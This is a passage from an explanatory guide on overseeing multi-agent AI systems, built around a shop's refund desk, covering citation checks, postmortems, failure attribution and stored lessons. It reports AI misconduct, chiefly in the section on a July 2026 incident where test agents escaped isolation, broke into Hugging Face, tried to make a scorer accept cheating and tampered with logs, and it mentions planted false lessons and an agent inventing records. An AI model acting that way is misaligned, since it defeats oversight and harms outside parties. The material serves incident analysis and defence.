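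Requiring citations doesn't ensure that the sources themselves are correct. In the AI Village, opening the empty contact file would have exposed the error, but if o3 had filled it with 93 invented people, every citation would have matched the file. For important facts, a verifier needs a second record from an independent source, such as the payment company's record of a sale.

A rule that requires only supporting evidence also allows that evidence to be selected misleadingly. Singha Roy and colleagues use the term "smoothing" for conclusions that have some support in the cited documents but are more decisive than the evidence as a whole justifies. They had one agent search the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion and another search for evidence against it or limits on it. A judge model then scored the overstatement from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counted as material.

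On one set of research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with about half of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. In a sample, a person agreed with 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, so the true shares may be lower. Reports often presented a result from one setting as a general rule, or combined separate findings into a claim that no source had tested.

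Singha Roy and colleagues reduced smoothing by giving agents the full documents and telling them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. Together, these changes cut the share of materially overstated conclusions from 29% to 12% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. Either change alone helped less. A company can apply this by asking its verifier to look for evidence both for and against each claim.

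Finally, an agent can draw a wrong conclusion from true and complete sources. The mistaken $32 refund for the toaster matched the list price in the order file, so checking the citations would not have revealed the error. The verifier still has to redo the calculation, and it may repeat the error if it misreads the policy as the payments agent did.

### The refund desk's citation rule

The shop adds these requirements to its hand-over notes:

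- Each factual claim gives the record, the line and the exact words or number copied from it.
- The payment company's record settles the price and card, the delivery company's record settles the arrival date, and the warehouse report settles the condition of a returned item. The customer's message counts only as evidence of what she reports.
- The log must show that the records agent opened each order file or warehouse report during this case.
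- An agent marks any fact without a source as "unconfirmed", and the gate refuses a refund that depends on one.

The gate checks the proposal for the fourth lamp against these rules and returns it because the claim about the policy has no source and the words "loose wire" do not appear in the report on this lamp. They come from the report on the third lamp, which the payments agent had confused with the fourth. The agent corrects the note, quotes "no fault found" and now recommends refusing the refund, and every citation in the new proposal passes.

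The supervisor sees in the warehouse report that the test lasted ten minutes, but the customer had written that the lamp starts to flicker after about an hour. The supervisor asks the warehouse for a longer test, the lamp flickers, and she approves the $60.

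## Investigating failures after they happen

A refund can pass the gate, the verifier and the citation rule and still be wrong. Someone then has to stop further harm, find out how the error got through, and change the system to make similar errors less likely.

### The order of the work

One named person should lead the investigation, with the power to stop the agents without asking anyone else. The work then follows this order:

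1. Contain the failure. The lead sets the gate to refuse the affected action, or withdraws the agents' credentials. Telling the agents to stop is only a stated rule.
2. Preserve the records. Someone copies the logs, files and settings before anybody restarts or repairs anything, and stores the copies where no agent can change them.
3. Notify those affected. They need to know what happened, how to protect themselves and when they will hear more. They can act on this without knowing the cause, so the message shouldn't wait for it.
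4. Rebuild the timeline. It runs from the first departure from normal to the moment somebody noticed, and it includes what people did as well as what agents did.
5. Separate the causes. What started a failure is often different from what spread it or hid it.
6. Assign the changes. Each change needs one owner and a deadline.
7. Check that the changes work. The owner recreates the failure in a test copy of the system and confirms that the new check stops it.

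Pressure to repair things quickly works against this order. Wei Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant built on language models, with Anthropic's Claude as an engineering collaborator. Wu (2026) explains in *When Errors Become Narratives* that an AI collaborator can match a symptom to a plausible repair very quickly. In one case, a problem received five successive "fixes" when copying a single file would have solved it. Wu's procedure therefore requires a diagram of the whole causal chain before any fix.

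Missing records can also mislead an investigator. The assistant's backups to an external disk failed for 60 days because the operating system denied scheduled jobs access to the disk. It also denied access to the diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing, and the logs recorded the empty results as normal. Six explanations were wrong before the operating system's own log showed the refusals. A tool that collects evidence should record "access refused" separately from "nothing found".

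### The records an investigator needs

Most of these records have to exist before the failure, because nobody can recover an unlogged message afterwards.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Did a supplier's update change the agent's behaviour? |
| Instructions and policies, as the agent received them | Did the agent break a rule, or did it never receive the rule? |
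| Messages between agents, in order | Where did a fact or a rule change? |
| Tool calls, results and refusals | What did the agent do, apart from what it reported? |
| Permissions in force at the time | Should the gate have blocked the action? |
| Approvals, with the information on the approver's screen | Could the approver have noticed the problem? |
| Files and data as they were before the action | Can an engineer run the case again? |

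In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much some of these records help. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts labelled the component and the step at fault in each. A model that searched only the agents' outputs named the right step in 17% of cases. Adding the agents' inputs, their configuration and the system's design raised this to 30%, and letting the model rerun parts of the case raised it to 33%. The model knew the correct answer to each task, which an investigator may not. Still, the comparison suggests a company should log what each agent received as well as what it wrote.

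### What "blameless" can mean for a model

In software operations, investigators running a blameless postmortem assume that people acted reasonably on what they knew at the time. They ask why the mistake was easy to make and why nothing stopped it. They avoid blame because staff who expect punishment hide their mistakes, and the company then can't learn from them.

Fear of losing a job is one reason to keep postmortems blameless, and it applies to the people who wrote a model's instructions, set its permissions and approved its actions, though not to the model itself. Another reason applies better to models. Investigators who settle for "the model made it up" stop too early, just as they would with "the clerk was careless". In a blameless postmortem, they assume the model's error will happen again and ask why the system gave the model bad information or acted on its answer.

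In a blameless postmortem, investigators can still name the model as a cause. If it misbehaves despite sound instructions and accurate information, the remedy may be further training or a different model. People also remain accountable. The supervisor at the refund desk, for example, still answers for its payments even if nobody blames her in the postmortem.

An agent's explanation of its mistake is weak evidence, because the model writes it afterwards, when someone asks, and it may not describe what produced the action. The investigator should check it against the log like any other claim.

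### Twenty-two failures that raised no alarm

Wu's assistant had been running since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs and models from eight providers. By the end of the study it had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks on its rules and settings. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, it had 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automatic indicator looked normal. Some of these silences lasted hours, and the longest was the 60-day backup failure. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

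| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaved differently from the test one | 1 | An invalid character stopped a monitoring script |
| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| Something suppressed the error or removed its cause | 5 | The owner got a vague "Bad Gateway" alert after three programs had dropped the real cause, a used-up quota |
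| The system turned an error into believable text | 4 | A daily report described a crisis that had not happened |
| Somebody missed a step, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule |

The invented crisis began when a malformed character broke a request during a job that summarised about 290 notes. The program wrote its error messages where the notes' contents belonged. A second model, asked to find themes in that material, found error codes and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". The assistant sent this to its owner as a routine report. Changing a few characters of code to send error messages to a separate channel would have prevented the false report.

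People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading what the assistant sent them and asking questions such as why a summary looked shallow or why yesterday's analysis had not arrived. Software tests found almost none, but this was inevitable because any failure they caught in time never became a silent incident. The 70% figure comes from one system with an unusually attentive owner. Even so, it is a good reason to have someone read the output regularly, and Wu now sets aside half an hour a week for this, when nobody may write code. A daily review by a language model also found real faults, including two in the review itself.

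### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu sorts the causes of each incident into three kinds. The trigger is the event that starts the failure, the amplifier is the weakness that spreads it, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing it. In the invented crisis, the malformed character was the trigger, and the mixing of error messages with data was the amplifier. The concealer seems to have been the finished report, which looked like any other.

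The distinction matters because a team usually finds the trigger first and may stop there. Removing one malformed character leaves the system exposed to the next one. New triggers will keep arriving from outside, but the amplifiers and concealers are part of the system, so its owner can remove them. According to Wu, every repeated failure in the study followed a fix that addressed only the trigger.

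A failure can have all three causes even when every component works as designed. In one incident, an agent saved a harmless "task complete" note in a file whose name had a special meaning to the software. The note switched on a mode in which the agent answered every message with a short code. Another program removed that code before delivery, so the owner got no replies for 13 hours. The amplifier was the agent's permission to write to a file that controlled its behaviour, and the lasting remedy was to remove that permission.

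### What the checks caught before and after

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents. The checks on rules and settings already in place before each incident would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the checks missed a kind of problem that nobody had thought of. Wu then scored whether the checks added after each incident would stop the same kind of failure from recurring, and counted 13 of the 15 as blocked. An incident needed a score of only half or more to be counted as blocked.

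Wu concludes that such checks prevent old failures from returning but do not predict new ones. The first figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the study included only incidents that the automatic indicators had missed, which almost guaranteed a result close to 0 of 15. Nor does it measure how many other failures the checks had prevented. The second figure is a judgement about what would happen, not a count of failures that the new checks stopped.

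### From a single fix to an automatic scanner

Wu describes three stages that a lesson can go through. First, somebody repairs the faulty line of code. Next, the team writes a general rule, such as "error messages must never enter a data file". Finally, a program scans the whole system for violations every day and whenever the code changes.

The first stage, repairing the failure, protects only the place where it happened. In one case, a script failed because it used a component without loading it. Two days after the repair, an automated tool made the same mistake in eight other scripts. A general rule covers every script, but only if everyone who writes code remembers it. By the end of the study, Wu had 23 general rules and 14 scanners. All the failures that recurred were ones whose lessons had stopped at the first stage, and none recurred after its lesson reached the scanner stage.

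That record covers a few weeks at most, which is too short for zero recurrences to rule out a low rate. Mistakes that a program can scan for may also be inherently easier to prevent. New kinds of silent failure kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, and some came from the defences themselves. For example, a helper meant to retry failed operations stopped 20 scripts partway through. Wu now tries to retire an old mechanism before adding a new one.

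A scanner can also fail silently, so Wu's team tests each new check by deliberately introducing the violation it should catch, confirming that the alarm sounds, and then undoing the change. During one such test, the alarm didn't sound. The program that ran the checks had been reading the wrong field for 67 of them, so for months it had run empty code and reported a pass. Normal results would not have exposed this, because a working check also reports a pass when it finds no violation.

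The team later tested the checks against 16 kinds of damage, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The checks caught all 16 only after the team added new checks in response to the first attempt. This shows that the repairs worked on those cases, but it is little evidence that the checks would catch damage the team had not thought of.

Wu and Claude built the system, wrote the postmortems, classified the causes and graded the checks. Claude also drafted the paper. Wu acknowledges that no independent person repeated any of the classifications. The postmortems and code are public, so someone else could do this. Until then, the paper is most useful as a worked example of a thorough procedure, and other companies should not use its percentages as targets.

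### Whether a model can find the step at fault

Rebuilding a timeline takes a lot of reading, and several research groups have tried to have a model do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual test, Who&When. Three experts labelled 184 failures with the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. This took them about 84 hours, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases.

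The best automated method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time. Results have improved since then. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the test's short logs, which average about nine steps, and on its long logs, which can exceed 100 steps.

| Method | Agent, short | Step, short | Agent, long | Step, long |
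|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, one step at a time | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Liao and colleagues | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

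Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace information backwards from the visible failure and pick up to four suspect steps. A model then judges which correction would have saved the task. Their figures, like the two rows from 2025, come from tests in which the model wasn't given the correct answer to the task. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked newer models to locate the error. Their percentages for long logs are consistent with a set of only 28, so 39.3% would be 11 correct answers, and the differences between models on those logs mean little. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, reached 53.2% on short logs, slightly above anything in the table, but their method uses the correct answer to the task.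 They advise using such tools to assist human analysis, not to replace it.

A model therefore identifies the right step about half the time on short logs and at best about 40% of the time on long ones. That is accurate enough to suggest where a person should read first, but not to decide which agent to change. The methods may be more reliable when their results are combined across many cases. On the long logs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, though they were often wrong about individual cases.

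Real logs can be far longer than these. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies 50 failures whose logs had a median length of 286,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 tended to settle on a plausible cause early. When the researchers repeatedly told it to look for evidence it had not yet examined, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.471 to 0.608. Asking it only to reconsider raised the score to 0.479. For GPT-5.5, both instructions worked equally well. On short logs, further questioning often turned right answers into wrong ones, because the model had already seen most of the evidence.

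Which agent is at fault also depends on how fault is defined. Suppose the payments agent proposes the wrong amount and the verifier passes it. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the payments agent is at fault because its error came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the verifier, because the system could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error. A postmortem can avoid this dispute by listing both agents.

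### Testing a cause by running the case again

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that an investigator can't tell, even from a careful reading of a log, whether a step caused the failure or merely came before it. To test a suspect step, the investigator restores the system to the moment before it, changes only that step, and lets the same agent continue.

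Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a test on this principle, using a simulated online shop whose agents handle refunds, recalls and stock. A model reads a failed run, chooses one step and supplies a replacement action. The original agent then continues five times from that point. Because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help, the researchers also repeat its original action five times and subtract that result:

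causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the new action and in one of five with the original, the causal repair is 60 percentage points. The best of 13 recent models averaged 51.3 points on 62 failures. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably, and there were five failures that no model repaired. A successful repair doesn't prove that the chosen step was the earliest cause.

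The same researchers tested five models as live supervisors, which could replace one action before it took effect but had no information about whether the run would fail. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing finished runs but the weakest of the five at supervising live ones. A model that writes good postmortems may therefore not be a good approver.

Replay is practical only if the company has kept the earlier state of its data and has a test copy in which no money can move. Several runs are necessary, because a single success could be luck.

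### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards. The agents escaped their isolated environment, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to an unreleased research model.

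Hugging Face independently discovered the attack, which took place from 11 to 13 July, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI was investigating a problem in its own systems when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, which Hugging Face had already done. OpenAI learned from this exchange that its agents were responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). It first disclosed this publicly on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's warning came too late for Hugging Face to use because OpenAI had not recognised what its own agents were doing, which shows that fast notification depends on monitoring as much as on honesty.

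Two reports appeared on 26 August, a 37-page one by OpenAI and a 91-page one by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

OpenAI could trace events further back, and its investigation also covered its own conduct. According to CyberScoop (2026), the company found that the behaviour had emerged in May, more than two months before the attack, and concluded that alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) had failed as much as security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI also concluded in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The company therefore had a control that could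 have exposed the problem, but it wasn't working where the problem arose.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI on the outside investigation, which focused on how the agents behaved and reasoned (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal its answers. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that the agents spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheating and also tried to tamper with logs. The attempted tampering is the best reason to store records where no agent can reach them.

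One agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. Such a refusal can serve as an early warning if the system passes it to a person immediately.

The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they mark. But OpenAI set the period they could examine. Fortune gives it as 7 to 13 July, while the web version by Wijk and colleagues lists dates from 26 June. Both periods begin well after May, so the outside report can't independently confirm how the behaviour arose. The LessWrong commenter criticised these terms and called for access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced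 the behaviour and whether the planned changes would address the causes. It estimates that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

After its investigation, OpenAI set out a plan to tighten network access and isolation in its research systems, monitor models' written reasoning, change how it trains and audits models, and centralise incident response. The plan covers both the model and the security around it, consistent with the finding that both had failed. It also includes regular automated security tests, which are the most important part to follow because they can show whether the planned safeguards work.

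Few companies will face an incident on this scale, but the same division of labour is useful for smaller incidents. Insiders know where the records are and can act on the same day. Outsiders have less reason to protect earlier decisions, but this helps only if they can choose which dates and records to examine.

### A postmortem at the refund desk

The shop used to deduct $6 for return postage when a customer sent back an unwanted item. On Monday it made these returns free. This is its postmortem:

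- Failure: the desk refunded $42 instead of $48 for an unwanted kettle. Another 18 customers also received $6 too little.
- Discovery: the supervisor found the error after three days, while checking a random sample of cases.
- Timeline: on Monday at 9 a.m. the shop published the new policy, and at 6 p.m. the gate paid the first wrong refund. On Wednesday the kettle's owner asked about the missing $6, and the coordinator quoted the old policy to her. On Thursday at 10 a.m. the supervisor read that reply.
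- Containment: at 10:05 she blocked refunds for unwanted items. By 10:30 an engineer had copied the model versions, instructions, messages, permission table, approvals and both policies.
- Notification: by 3 p.m. she had written to all 19 customers. She paid them the missing $114 outside the desk, because the gate blocks a second refund on an order.
- Trigger: the policy changed.
- Amplifier: the harness gave the payments agent and the verifier the same saved copy of the old policy. Updating that copy was nobody's job.
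- Concealer: the two agents' amounts matched, and the quotations from the saved policy were accurate, so every check passed.
- Test of the cause: the engineer ran the kettle case five times with each policy. The desk proposed $42 every time with the old one and $48 every time with the new one.

| Change | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Fix: replace the saved policy | Engineer | Thursday, done |
| Rule: every saved document has an owner who keeps it current | Supervisor | Friday |
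| Scanner: before the 6 p.m. payments, compare each saved document with the published one, and hold the payments if they differ | Engineer | Next Wednesday |

The engineer checks the scanner by changing one amount in a test copy of the policy. The test payments go through, because the scanner compares only version numbers. The engineer rewrites the scanner to compare the full text and repeats the test, and this time it holds the payments.

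## Putting lessons back into the system

The refund desk's postmortem led to a scanner for outdated policies. Lessons that a program can't test go as text into a lesson memory, which agents read before or during later tasks. A mistaken lesson there can spoil every task in which an agent follows it.

### The forms a lesson can take

| Form | What makes it apply next time | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
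| Note | The harness shows it to the agent before each task | The agent ignores it, or applies it too widely |
| Worked example | A search finds a past case that resembles the new one | The search misses it, or finds a case that is only superficially similar |
| Changed instruction | Every agent in the role reads it | It gets lost in a long prompt or contradicts another instruction |
| Test | Somebody runs it before each change to the system | It covers one case, and its expected answer goes out of date |
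| Enforced rule | The gate applies it to every action | It blocks good actions, or stays in force after the policy changes |
| New training | The model itself behaves differently | It changes other behaviour too, and nobody can delete it like a note |

The silent failures Wu describes recurred only when the lesson had gone no further than a single repair, which is a reason to record lessons in forms that don't rely on anyone's memory. Worked examples depend most on the search that retrieves them. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) warns that missing or poorly matched examples can make an agent worse at new tasks. Even a good match can mislead if the new situation differs slightly, according to the survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026). The survey also describes hybrid systems that collect lessons as text and periodically train them into the model.

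### From Reflexion to ReasoningBank

Reflexion, a method from 2023, had an agent write a comment on its failed attempt and keep it for later attempts. Later systems carried lessons from one task to another. ExpeL extracted general rules from past runs, and Agent Workflow Memory saved reusable procedures (Nakayashiki, 2026, *Lessons from Luck*).

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that draws lessons from an agent's successes and failures. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded, without an answer key. It then writes strategies from a success or warnings from a failure, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. When a new task arrives, the system finds similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, this raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8%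 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Whether stored lessons help on new tasks

A newer comparison found smaller gains. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested a DeepSeek model on eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments and customer service. Its average score was 79.5 without memory, 80.3 with ExpeL, 81.6 with Agent Workflow Memory and 81.7 with ReasoningBank. On the retail tasks, which are closest to the refund desk, the agent scored slightly lower with each of the three methods than without memory, though the gaps were small compared with the variation between trials. The researchers built each memory once, whereas ReasoningBank normally adds lessons after every task.

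Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared what an agent should keep. They tested three open models on three sets of tasks, and these are simple averages of the nine results:

| What the agent kept | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Reflexion's comments | 52.9% |
| Rules drawn from past runs | 49.0% |
| Records of past runs | 53.5% |
| Records, with advice written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

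The last row shows the researchers' own method. Memory helped on average, but in some cases it made results much worse. On household tasks, ExpeL cut one model's success rate from 29.3% to 7.2%.

Repeated rewriting can also ruin good lessons. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 19 pattern puzzles that it could solve without memory. The model updated its lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solution available. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one. Choosing only puzzles that the model could already solve exaggerates the fall, but average success also dropped from 58.5% to 38.5% in a test with 33 puzzles and ten repeats.

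Stronger models that managed their own memory improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, 80% at its best and 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so it still gained overall. Comparing the final score with the highest one overstates the decline, because the highest score is partly luck. Zhang and colleagues found that models grouped unlike cases together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson held, and fitted lessons too closely to a narrow run of cases. It therefore seems wise to keep the original records and to avoid having a model rewrite the memory after every task.

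### How mistaken lessons get in

A lesson can be wrong even if nobody tampers with the memory. For example, a model may conclude that agents should avoid a reliable tool because it failed once by chance. Nakayashiki tested this with 11 current models in 256 invented situations. Each situation offered two tools and a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, which showed that one was clearly more reliable. After a chance failure of the better tool, models chose the worse one 11.6% of the time if they read a lesson written from that failure, and 0.4% of the time if they read an irrelevant note instead. They had the log in both cases and could have checked the lesson against it.

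Six models showed a clear effect. For the other five, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, any effect was below 10 percentage points. Changing the instruction for writing lessons also helped. When the instruction told the writer to judge a decision by what the agent knew beforehand, the rate fell to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that allowed the answer "nothing needs to change" reduced it to 3.1%. But every failure in the study was due to chance, so a writer with these instructions might be too slow to react when a tool really has broken.

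Deleting a bad lesson may not end its influence. An agent that follows a wrong rule leaves records of wrong actions, and a model that later studies those records may write the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this "error reproduction". They found associations between earlier and later lessons that are consistent with it, but these don't show how common it is.

### Linking a lesson to its evidence

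Lee and colleagues examined 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved three times out of three without memory. A judge model linked 184 of these failures (52%) to a lesson the agent had followed:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 |
| The lesson was sound but did not apply to the task | 41 |
| The agent misread or misused a sound lesson | 45 |
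| The agent followed a sound lesson when a better one was available | 28 |
| No link to memory | 171 |

In one household task, the agent had to look at a vase under a lamp. According to a stored rule, such a task ends once the lamp is on and the object is beside it, but the agent actually has to be holding the object. A record of one of the original runs showed this, but the agent had only the rule.

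The researchers' system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a summary of why the original run succeeded or failed, and to the full record of that run. The agent starts by reading all the lessons. Its instructions are to open the record whenever an action fails, or if a lesson lacks a necessary detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson. The agent can read these files but not change them.

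The average score was 87.0 with the same lessons but no links, and 90.2 with WikiTrace. The links also reduced the share of previously solved tasks that the agent failed, from 6.5% to 4.5%. When the agent ran again without memory, it failed 9.7% of such tasks, because its behaviour varies from run to run. A company that measures harm from memory therefore needs to compare its results with a rerun without memory.

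On the retail tasks, the score rose from 85.1 to 88.2, but this could be chance because results varied by several points between trials. WikiTrace also cost 17% more per task than the lessons alone. Of its eleven-point advantage over an agent without memory, about three points came from the links and the rest from the lessons, each of which states when it applies.

### Writing a rule straight after an incident

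AIR, short for Agent Incident Response, has an agent repair the damage from an incident and write a rule against a repeat. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, start from incident rules with three parts. The trigger names a tool, the check describes an incident in ordinary language, and the remedy lists what to do about it. The system then works in this order:

1. Detection: after the agent uses the named tool, it inspects its surroundings and decides whether the description fits.
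2. Containment and recovery: the agent follows the remedy with its own tools, and the original task ends.
3. Prevention: the agent writes a rule describing the kind of plan that led to the incident. AIR checks every later plan against this rule and blocks a matching action before it happens.

For example, a coding agent preparing a report on a computer's configuration copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. Under AIR, it deletes the copy and checks for others. It then writes a rule against plans that copy files from system folders into users' folders. Software outside the model blocks plans that match the rule, but a model decides whether a plan matches, so the rule is weaker than a gate's test of an amount or an address.

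Xiao and colleagues gave risky tasks to three types of agent, all running on GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one did chores in a simulated home (an "embodied" agent), and one used a web browser. The researchers wrote one set of incident rules, and GPT-5 wrote another after seeing three of theirs and some of the risky tasks. Nobody corrected the model's rules. The table compares the two sets, with totals for the developers' rules added up from the results for each type of risk:

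| | Code | Household | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents with developers' rules | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Detected, developers' rules | 96% | 100% | 94% |
| Detected, model's rules | 85% | 96% | 89% |
| Repaired, developers' rules | 100% | 92–94% | 98% |
| Repaired, model's rules | – | 89% | 85% |
| Repeat prevented, developers' rules | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| Repeat prevented, model's rules | 91% | 90% | 90% |

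The figure for code repairs covers only the 122 incidents that an agent could undo, so it excludes deleted files and published secrets. The figure for household repairs is a range because the paper gives two slightly different counts. The other repair and prevention figures are shares of detected incidents, except for code prevention, which is a share of all incidents.

The model's rules detected 4 to 11 percentage points fewer incidents than the developers' rules. Some were too narrow, such as a rule against putting a metal fork in a microwave, which misses other dangerous objects. Others were too vague, or included impossible remedies such as restoring a deleted file. The researchers conclude that people should check such rules. When agents had to work out their own repairs instead of using written remedies, success fell from 92% to 81% in the household tasks and from 98% to 77% in the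 browser.

To test prevention over time, the researchers ran the same tasks three times and kept the new rules between rounds. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 in 100 coding tasks, from 67 to 5 to 2 in 100 household tasks, and from 8 to 1 to 0 in 50 browser tasks. This is good evidence that AIR stops repeats of known incidents, but weaker evidence about new ones, because the tasks were the same in each round. The developers had also based their incident rules on the test's risk categories, and a company won't have a list of its future incidents.

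AIR mistook no harmless events for incidents in 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, although the browser agent completed only eight of its 35. These results don't show how often the new preventive rules would block harmless plans, which a company should know before it lets a model add rules unsupervised. AIR's checks also made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

### Who may change the memory

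Someone could plant a false lesson, for instance in a document that an agent later summarises as advice. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, recommend source labels, separate memories for different users, and checks that stored material is still current. They offer these as general safeguards and don't measure their effect.

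Writing to a shared memory changes what other agents do, so separation of duties should apply. An agent may propose a lesson, but a person or a separate approver should decide whether to store it, and only the gate should be able to write to the memory. Text from a customer or a website can be evidence for a lesson but should never become an instruction simply because an agent copied it.

Each lesson also needs to list the records behind it, the cases it covers, its owner and an expiry date. When the owner removes a lesson, they should look for others derived from it and mark the runs that followed it, so that no model learns the same mistake from those runs.

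### Testing a lesson before storing it

An approver who only reads a lesson can easily miss its side effects. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, instead treat each lesson as a hypothesis that states when it applies, what the agent should do, what should improve and how to check the result. Their system tries the lesson temporarily and compares the agent's results with and without it on three groups of cases:

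- Eight cases that the lesson should help. The average score must rise by at least 3 percentage points.
- Sixteen cases chosen to expose a lesson that applies too widely, including look-alikes. At most 5% may fail.
- Sixteen cases that the agent already solves. The average loss must not exceed 1 percentage point.

If a lesson helps but causes harm in an identifiable type of case, the system narrows it once and tests it again. In one run, the system accepted 104 of 380 lessons and rejected another 101 that had helped enough in the first group, because they did too much harm elsewhere. Judging lessons only by whether they fixed the original problem would have let in about as many bad lessons as good ones.

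When Tang and colleagues removed the second group of cases, the share of accepted lessons that proved harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Replacing the tests with a model's opinion reduced success on retail tasks from 72.4% to 68.1%. These results come from a single preprint, and the method works only where someone can check whether a task succeeded.

With 16 cases and a 5% limit, one failure is enough to reject a lesson. But a lesson that passes all 16 could still fail in up to about 17% of such cases, by the same calculation as for the 50 negotiations, so lessons need monitoring after approval. The researchers' system stops using lessons that cause too many violations.

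A company can do a simpler version by hand. It first replays the incident several times with the memory switched off, because a failure that doesn't return may have happened by chance. It then replays the incident with the lesson, and runs similar cases, look-alikes and previously solved cases with and without the lesson. It should repeat the comparison when the model changes, since a newer model may not need the lesson.

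### The refund desk's lesson

A model reads the postmortem on the outdated saved policy and proposes this lesson: "Always refund the full price."

That would have given the kettle's owner her $48. But it would also refund the toaster from the set at full list price and refund clearance items that had no fault, both of which the policy forbids. If both agents read the lesson, their amounts would match and the gate would let the wrong refunds through.

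The supervisor rewrites it:

- Lesson: before you calculate a refund, open the published returns policy. If the saved copy differs, follow the published one and report the difference.
- Scope: refund amounts only, for the payments agent and the verifier.
- Source: the postmortem on the $42 kettle refund, with both versions of the policy.
- Owner: the supervisor.
- Expiry: 30 days, or earlier if an enforced rule replaces it.

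The agents can't follow this lesson yet, because the permission table doesn't let them open the published policy. The engineer adds that permission to a test copy of the desk, puts the old policy back as the saved copy, and runs 40 cases with each version:

| Lesson | Unwanted items, correct | Look-alikes, correct | Other past cases, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
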